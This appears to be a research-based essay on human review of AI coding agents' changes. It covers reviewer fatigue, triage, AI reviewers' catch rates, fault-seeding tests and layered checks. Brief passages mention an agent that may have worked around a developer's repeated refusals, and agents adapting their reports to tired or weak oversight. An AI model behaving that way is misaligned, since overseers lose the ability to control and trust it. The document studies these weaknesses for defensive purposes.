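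People wrote 28% of the review comments. Of those, 28% told an agent what to do, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", and another 7% triggered automatic tools. The rest included real criticism, but also comments like "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks", so at most 18% of all the comments could have been a person's own assessment of the code.

People who steer an agent have sometimes inspected its work too. Somebody who writes "@copilot keep reservations whose payment is in progress" has read the theatre's diff carefully, but the researchers' program would still classify the comment as steering because it contains an agent's name next to a command. The program would classify "@copilot fix the failing tests" the same way, though its writer may not have opened the diff.

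In the projects with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, but steering made up 26% of their comments on agents' changes and under 2% on human-written ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for open-source AI research projects. AI-written pull requests there were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted pull requests by contributor. Accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of pull requests got a review less than 30% of the time. Both results suggest that the volume from a few sources matters more than whether an AI wrote the code.

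### What reviewers say it does to them

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads. They also surveyed 2,590 others, chosen at random from people who had recently commented on code there. They asked some of those who had worked in the profession before AI-assisted coding about fatigue, and 322 answered. Of these, 56% agreed that code review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. Similarly, 53% agreed that they had less patience and focus, and 19% disagreed.

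This may lead to less thorough reviews. When others were asked how often they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said it happened more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% said less often. Some of the pressure comes from code authors. One interviewee said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

Only 9% of recipients answered the survey, and those with a grievance had more reason to respond. Respondents were also comparing the present with their memory of several years earlier. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but more than twice as many agreed as disagreed, so only a large response bias would reverse the direction. The survey doesn't show how many more faults the tired reviewers missed.

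### Choosing what people read

A team that can't read every change can choose which ones to read. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to identify the fifth of agents' pull requests that would take the most effort to review. It does this as soon as they arrive, from facts such as the number of lines and the types of files. Reviewers who looked only at the 20% of changes the model ranked highest would see 69% of the high-effort ones, compared with 20% if they chose at random. The invented team would read 12 changes a day and have half an hour for each.

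Most of the model's accuracy comes from the size of the change. Given one change that took a lot of effort to review and one that took little, the model ranked the first higher 96% of the time, while counting changed lines did so 93% of the time. The model's advantage was larger on projects it hadn't seen in training, where it scored 83% and the line count scored 65%.

The bigger difficulty is that Dao and colleagues measured how "costly" a pull request was by the number of reviews and comments it received. A change that everybody ignored therefore counts as not costly, and their data come from the same collection in which Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for most of the changes made by agents. To some extent, the model must have learned which changes people skip. It is still a reasonable guide to where reviewing time will go, and Dao and colleagues mainly want to spare maintainers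 from long, badly prepared submissions. But it is a poor guide to where the faults are, and it would rank the 12-line cancel function near the bottom.

Meta sorts by risk instead. Its system, RADAR, scores each change by how likely it is to cause a failure in the live product. To skip human review, a change must have a low score, come from an approved source, and pass automatic checks. A language model must also be confident that every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. By default, only the safest 5% of changes that people write qualify. Some of Meta's automated changes come from standing instructions to an agent, and those with "test" in their name don't qualify, so that no agent changes the testing system without human review. A similar rule would have sent the developer the theatre's change from 45 to 10.

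RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The merged changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused failures in the live product a fiftieth as often. But Meta chose them because they were safe, so they ought to do better whoever reviews them. To find out what human review would have added, Meta would need to have people review a random sample of the qualifying changes as well and compare the results. Still, the much lower failure rate shows that the score and the other conditions pick out safe changes.

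### What AI reviewers catch

The other obvious remedy is to let an AI read everything first. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on real bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it, gave that pull request to an AI reviewer without saying it had a bug, and checked whether the bug appeared among the reviewer's top five findings. On 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, the best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. A model released about five months earlier found 47.7%.

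The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. The second figure is more important because those bugs had already got past whatever review the projects gave them.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure in *CR-Bench-v2*, where their best systems found about a third of known bugs. This is unsurprising, because they used older models and simpler set-ups in which the model reads the diff and sometimes criticises its own review. They also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. Judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible could easily pick one that misses most bugs.

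AI reviewers do worst where a person's knowledge matters most. In Yang and colleagues' study, they were weaker on large changes and on bugs that depend on code elsewhere. Their scores fell by up to 25.5% on two private company codebases, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. Some also accepted a misleading description of the change as accurate, which is a risk when the same agent writes both the code and its description.

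The study also counted only the bugs found, not the false alarms. With up to five findings on each of its 62 daily changes, the invented team could have 310 findings a day, and checking them at a minute each would take 310 of its 360 minutes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents said that AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time. Using AI for reviews was also associated with slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because the people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

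### Do people read less after an AI has approved?

There is little direct evidence on this. In the company study, AI reviews spread while the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell, but the number of new pull requests rose sharply at the same time, which could explain both. Newman and colleagues found that 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI, but this finding doesn't measure whether they read less.

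Yang and colleagues summarise a controlled study with expert developers, which is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Reviewers who received an AI-written review focused on the code it pointed to. They found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. A serious fault that an AI review doesn't mention may therefore get less attention than it would without the review.

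If an AI reviewer finds 64% of faults and a careful person finds half of the rest, together they find 82%. If the person relaxes and finds only a tenth of the rest, the total falls to 68%, which is still more than the 50% a careful person would find alone. On these assumptions, a complacent reviewer with an AI does better than a diligent one without. But the assumptions favour the AI, since the faults it misses are probably harder than average for a person to find too. Those faults would also include a larger share like the late payer, which only somebody who knows the theatre would think of.

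In the causal account that Agarwal and colleagues built from practitioners' writing, reviewers who read less closely learn less, which makes them worse at reviewing later. The practitioners disagreed about whether fully automatic review makes code better or worse.

### Making authors vouch for the code

Triage and AI reviewers don't slow the arrival of new changes. Asking authors to vouch for what they submit does, because someone has to read each change first. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated a check by the author before submission, either by hand or with an AI reviewer, as the most helpful of 14 remedies that teams had tried. When the author uses an AI reviewer, the person who should know the code best also sorts the good AI comments from the bad ones.

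The person submitting a change often doesn't understand it. In the same survey, 49% said that authors who couldn't explain a change had become more common, and 26% said less common. Requiring a signed statement that "I have read and understood this change" would do little to fix this, since an agent can write that sentence too.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners which signs make an AI-written change from a newcomer believable. Of these, 82% gave great weight to a professional response to the first feedback, 81% to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me", and 23% to an active GitHub profile. It is hard to answer feedback well without understanding the change, although it gets easier if the author passes the question to the agent. The theatre developer could ask a contributor what happens when Ben sends a cancellation for Anna's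 booking, which would make him consider the case if he hadn't already.

### Who pays

Without such rules, the extra work falls on the reviewer. One of Rahman and colleagues' respondents described a change that saves its author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour. The paper uses the term *reviewability debt* for the work of finding out what a finished-looking change is for, what testing it has had and who owns it. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about unequal effort, 43% described strain or frustration at having this work passed on to them.

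Of the 239 reviewers, 81% treat suspected drive-by AI submissions from newcomers differently. Many ask for a discussion first or hold the newcomer to a stricter standard than regular contributors. Among those who wrote about unequal effort, about 57% said they explain and mentor more when they can see that the author has put in work. An honest beginner whose code looks like unedited AI output may therefore get a checklist instead of the mentoring she would once have received. The paper also cites a study of 294 projects, which estimated that one-time contributors' merge rate was 18% lower than it would have been without the influx of AI contributions.

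Most respondents didn't think fairness meant treating every submission alike. They accepted stricter handling of submissions that lacked evidence or effort, but objected to stricter handling just because the author had used AI. That distinction works best if the rules require things anyone can supply, such as a test, a smaller change or an answer to a question, and if a rejected author can resubmit with them. Respondents were reporting their views, and a tired reviewer may not apply them so evenly.

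Some respondents wanted to limit how many AI-written pull requests one contributor can have open at once, which would put the burden of waiting back on the author. The invented team could read everything only if the limit held the total to 21 changes a day, about as many as it handled before it had agents. A company that has just ordered twice the output is unlikely to accept that. If the team keeps merging 62 a day, it can follow He and colleagues' advice and decide in advance which kinds of change may be merged without human review, so that the 41 it can't read aren't just the ones that arrive late in the day.

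## Testing whether review catches errors and how far to rely on it

A team that has decided which changes people must read still doesn't know how many errors those people catch. Approval rates don't measure this, revert rates barely change with it, and reviewers who miss an error usually feel confident. The team can measure it directly by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers find.

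Airports test their screeners every day with fake threats. An X-ray machine with *threat image projection* adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. If the screener reports the threat, the machine tells her it was a test and shows her the bag again without it, because the bag still needs checking. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. A software team that plants faults to test its reviewers faces many of the same problems.

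### Choosing and hiding the faults

A project's own history is the best source of faults for testing reviewers. Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on old pull requests that had introduced real bugs, and a team can test a human reviewer the same way, with a pull request that person has never seen. These faults are realistic, but they don't include any that nobody has found yet.

When testers plant faults to measure how well review works, the result depends on which kinds they plant. *EverydayBench* (2026) measured how well AI judges detect faults planted in agents' work. A simple judge caught 97% of citations swapped for one from a different website, 78% of those swapped for another page on the same site, and 74% of altered numbers. If the testers had planted only the first kind, the judge would have looked nearly perfect.

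Omissions need particular care because people easily miss them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The testers made some of these errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. The theatre's tester could do the same with a correct version of the cancel function by deleting the two lines that compare the booking's customer with the logged-in user. The tester would also need to delete the test that fails without those lines, because otherwise a red cross beside the diff would reveal the error.

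A second person should then check that each planted fault is real. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers checked 40 of their own planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors, and 5 ambiguous. If the same proportion of 20 planted faults were invalid or ambiguous, a perfect reviewer would seem to miss three or four.

The planted faults also have to look like ordinary work, with one fault per change, the usual author's name, and a summary as positive as usual. They should also be rare. If the example team with 62 changes a day plants faults in 2% of them, that comes to about 1.2 a day, so planting 20 takes about 16 working days. A higher rate would finish the test sooner, but people find frequent targets more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate how well reviewers catch faults.

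### Counting and cleaning up

The team can tell whether a rejection caught a real error only if it knows what the reviewer found. In an experiment described in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), eight people looked for planted errors in a paper written by an agent and recorded a summary, location and explanation for each finding.

To count false rejections, the team needs changes it knows are sound. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four versions of each paper, one clean and three with a few planted errors each. One person can't review the same change four times, but the team can give the clean version to one reviewer and a faulty version to another. Even a clean version may contain a real fault that nobody planted. The best judge in *EverydayBench* flagged 14 of 120 unaltered items, and only a closer look could show how many of those were false alarms. Buser and colleagues had no false alarm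 rate, because screeners stop ordinary bags for many good reasons, such as oversized bottles.

Planted faults must never reach customers. This is easy to ensure with permission prompts, because testers can change the displayed text without changing the real command, as Anthropic's researchers did. For pull requests, the team can plant the fault in a separate copy of the project, where pressing "approve" opens a notice and merges nothing. Somebody who isn't a reviewer should keep a list of the faults, and a program should block any release that contains one.

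The reviewer then has to review the original change. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the machine says it contains no threat. A developer who finds the planted error could similarly make the mistake of assuming the rest of the code is fine.

### What 12 out of 20 means

Suppose the theatre plants 20 faults and its reviewers catch 12. Their measured catch rate is 60%, but another 20 faults would probably give a different number. For a measured rate *p* and *n* faults, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the range of true rates that fit the result, at the usual 95% level:

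(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 12 out of 20, the range is 39% to 78%. More faults narrow it slowly:

| Faults planted | Caught | Range for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

The same formula applies to false rejections. If the reviewers reject 4 of 40 sound changes, the false rejection rate is 10%, with a range of 4% to 23%. All these ranges assume each fault is a separate trial. If one person reviewed all 20 faults, the result describes that person, not the team.

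A test with 20 faults is enough to show that a review process barely works. If people caught 3 of 20, close to the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the plausible range for the true catch rate would be 5% to 36%, which is low enough for the team to stop relying on approval prompts. Small improvements are much harder to detect. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 before a new rule and 15 of 20 after it, luck could easily explain the rise. To detect a real rise from 60% to 75% four times out of five, the team would need about 150 faults before the change and 150 after it.

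The total can also hide the most useful result, which is how the catch rate differs by type of fault. If reviewers in a test caught 9 of 10 wrong lines but only 3 of 10 omissions, their overall catch rate would be 60%. But if four in five of the agent's real faults are omissions, the reviewers would catch only about 42% of faults at work.

### Why not to score individuals

Buser and colleagues also worked out how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from skill rather than luck. About 100 images per screener in half a year gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. For decisions that affect somebody's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. Reaching 0.9 took 481.

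If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Cutting the airport test from 100 images to 20 (*k* = 0.2) lowers its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.32. If developers differ about as much as those screeners do, a ranking based on 20 faults each would mostly reflect chance.

### Objections to planting faults

The most obvious objection is the time this takes. If a convincing fault takes half an hour to make and a change takes 17 minutes to review, 20 faults take about 16 hours, and the team already can't read everything. Agents can save people time by writing the faults, as they did for *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, but a person still has to check them. The time is easiest to justify for risky changes. If reviewers turn out to catch almost nothing in some category, the team also gets back the time it was spending on those reviews.

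Some reviewers will feel tricked. Mitchell and colleagues, who suggest planting "canaries" in agents' output, admit that measuring oversight this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in performance reviews. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. People may also start hunting for canaries instead of doing the job. A software team would do better to announce the programme but keep the dates and places secret, and to publish only the team's total, since 20 faults are too few to support individual scores.

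The evidence is mixed on whether people's performance on artificial faults predicts how they handle real ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. Another found only a modest link between screeners' scores and their success in *covert tests*, in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through security, and no link in a second set of data. In the 1,184 covert tests that Buser and colleagues analyzed, screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the projected images. Seeded faults therefore seem good for spotting a weak process and tracking it over time, but the percentage of them that people catch is probably higher than the percentage of real faults they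 would catch.

The airport's average score rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the pictures, since the airport replaced only about a tenth of them each year. Similarly, if a team plants the theatre's missing ownership check every month, its reviewers will soon get good at finding that error, but not necessarily others.

### Signs to watch when nobody can plant faults

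Planting faults may be impossible in a small team where everyone knows every change, or in a system where even a copy is sensitive. Mitchell and colleagues propose indirect signs, such as reviewers disagreeing with the agent less often as a session goes on or the work gets more complex, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest checking whether the agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire, which might mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

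These signs have innocent explanations too. The rising approval rates in open-source projects could reflect better agents, and an experienced reviewer may ask fewer questions because she knows the code. The signs are most useful for deciding where to look more closely.

A better substitute is to have two people review the same changes without seeing each other's comments. Suppose Anna finds 12 faults, Ben finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Anna found 6 of Ben's 10, so her catch rate is about 60%, and the changes contain roughly 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 faults. This method uses real faults and doesn't require deceiving the reviewers. But both reviewers tend to find the easy faults, so the estimate of Anna's catch rate is too high, and the total leaves out faults that neither could recognise.

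### How several checks combine

People sometimes accept a weak check because others will follow it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic behind this idea. If the checks fail independently, the share of faults that passes all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses. Suppose approving the plan catches 40% of faults, permission prompts catch 20% and reviewing the diff catches 50%. Then

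0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24,

so 24% get through, which is half as many as with diff review alone. Independence makes layering look extremely powerful. In an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases bring the chance of a total failure down to one in ten billion, which takes only five of them.

Now suppose that the developer does all three checks by reading what the same agent has written about its work. If the summary leaves out a fault, none of the checks will reveal it. In the worst case, the plan and the prompts help her catch only faults that she would have caught in the diff anyway, so they add nothing and 50% get through. Each check on its own still has the same catch rate as before:

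| How the checks overlap | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| They fail independently | 24% |
| The summary hides 30% of faults from all three, and they are independent for the rest | 36% |
| Plan approval and prompts catch only what diff review would also catch | 50% |

An average catch rate also hides faults that a check never catches. No permission prompt shows the theatre's late-payment fault, so the prompts' catch rate for that fault is zero, however many dangerous commands they stop.

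A check is more independent when it uses information that doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work, such as the original request, the live site or a price from the aquarium's own website. A second AI model is of limited help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar models write, review and test the code, all three will miss some of the same flaws. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them.

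People can share blind spots too, especially if they see each other's verdicts. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, define *social loafing* as putting less effort into a task in a team than alone. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, loafing is more likely when a partner performs well. Earlier studies found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor one could even make people try harder. Approval from the team's most careful developer may therefore relax the next reviewer the most, so it is safer to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has reached her own.

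A team can use the same planted faults to test whether its three checks tend to miss the same errors. If the checks were independent, about 5 of 20 faults would get past all three. If 10 get past, the checks almost certainly share a blind spot.

### The argument for human review, premise by premise

An approval protects against a fault only if four things are true:

1. The person can see the fault in what she is shown.
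2. She can recognise it as a fault.
3. She has the time and a reason to object.
4. Her objection can still stop the action or undo it.

Review stops a fault only if every step succeeds, so its overall success rate is lower than that of any single step. Suppose 80% of faults are visible, the reviewer would recognise 60% of those, she has the time and motive to object to 70% of the ones she could recognise, and 90% of her objections come soon enough. Then review stops 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 30% of faults. These figures are invented, but the experiments in the earlier sections give some idea of which steps fail.

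*Seeing the fault* depends mostly on designers. Agents' summaries leave out most of what the agents did, and some permission prompts don't show what the command would do. People approved less than half as many unsafe requests when the prompt stated the facts and their combined effect. But a display can't highlight a line the agent left out.

Recognising errors seems to be the weakest step in reviewing plans and code. People trusted flawed errand plans as often as sound ones, and almost no reviewers noticed a password being written to a log. But reviewers do better when they know what a correct result looks like. Many more found the password when the instructions mentioned security, and people judged a robot's plans fairly well when the rules and the goal were on the screen.

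*Time and a reason to object* depend mostly on employers. The invented team has less than a minute to read each change. Anthropic's testers probably could have recognised most of the clearly dangerous commands, yet they refused few of them. At the company that ordered twice the output, a reviewer who blocks a change lowers a number that management is watching. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles, so that the person who checks the work doesn't benefit from approving it, and dropping targets that penalise reviewers for reading carefully.

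*Stopping or undoing the action* depends least on anyone's attention, because engineers can set it up in advance. It fails if the action is irreversible and the review comes too late, or if the agent works around a refusal, as Codex may have done when one developer repeatedly said no.

### How much weight to give it

Mitchell and colleagues take the most pessimistic view of the human reviewer, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the *irony of automation*, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready she is when it fails. They add that if a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write plans that are easy to skim.

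Their remedies go beyond better displays. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the work themselves to keep their skills. A missed canary could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. Several of these measures, including breaks, separate roles and audits of past decisions, work even when the reviewer's judgment is poor at that moment.

The long-term part of Mitchell and colleagues' thesis is the least certain. They rely on studies of other kinds of automation, research into AI use generally, and developers' own accounts. None of the work covered here has followed code reviewers to see whether they catch fewer errors over the years. Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts and asks the person to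 authorise the action. That difference is real but doesn't show that people can't adapt. Participants in the Python experiment caught more silent defects in the second round, after learning that they had missed some in the first.

Agent companies themselves have doubts about asking people to approve each action. In their replies to a US government consultation on agent security in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately tire users out with approval prompts. The usual proposal is *graduated autonomy*, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. But a long record of approvals doesn't show that an agent is reliable if nobody read what they were approving. Seeding errors or auditing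 a random sample would help show whether the approvals can be trusted.

There is still a good case for keeping people involved. Supervision improved results in some cases, such as the trip to Japan and the pre-ticked consent box. A reviewer who catches half the faults still prevents the damage those faults would have done. Reviewers also know things that tests don't cover, such as what "their bookings" means to a theatre. Even a rejection that only corrects a misunderstanding gives the agent information it didn't have.

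The case for relying less on review and more on tests, confinement and reversible actions is that fatigue doesn't weaken them. Suppose 5 changes in 100 are faulty, a missed fault takes ten hours to repair, and the reviewer catches half the faults. Repairing missed faults then takes an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 hours per change. Raising the catch rate to 75%, which is more than most of the experiments achieved, would halve that time. Keeping a copy that the team can restore, so that a repair takes one hour instead of ten, would cut the 0.25 hours by nine-tenths.

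That comparison leaves out harms that restoring a copy can't undo, such as a leaked password or a customer who missed the show. Tests also check only what somebody thought to test, and a sandbox would have let the cancel function through. For routine, reversible work, teams should rely mainly on these technical safeguards, and people can review a sample to check that the safeguards are working. A person should still decide on actions that nobody can undo, provided that the requests are few, each shows its effect, and the team has measured how often people catch a bad one. Without that measurement, a team shouldn't let an agent do something more dangerous just because a person reviews it.

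### Who answers for an unread approval

The theatre's records have the developer's name beside every approval, so if a stranger cancels Anna's seats, the records will show that a person checked the code.

When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls that person a *moral crumple zone*. They protect the system by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, and an auxiliary tank that stayed full misled the operators. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Newspapers nevertheless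 blamed the accident mainly on human error.

An unread approval is only partly like this. The operators tried to understand the plant and couldn't, whereas a developer who approves a 12-line function without opening it could have read it, so Elish's concept doesn't excuse her. But if she had less than a minute to read each change and a manager who counted merges, others decided in advance that she wouldn't read it. The four premises help to divide the responsibility. Whoever designed an approval prompt that hides the effect of approving is responsible for her missing information, as whoever set the workload is for her lack of time. If she had the facts, the knowledge, the time and the power to refuse, most of the responsibility is hers.

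Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions a legal duty, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override, reverse or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

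The list covers three of the four premises fairly well (seeing, recognising and stopping) but doesn't mention having enough time. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware. Article 14 is more concrete about remote biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

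None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

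A coding agent working on a theatre's booking site is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so the theatre has to make its own rule. An easy one is to stop recording every merge as "approved" and instead record whether a person read the change, only checked that the tests passed, or let it through unread under a rule the team had agreed on. When something goes wrong, the record would then show who had decided that the change didn't need reading.
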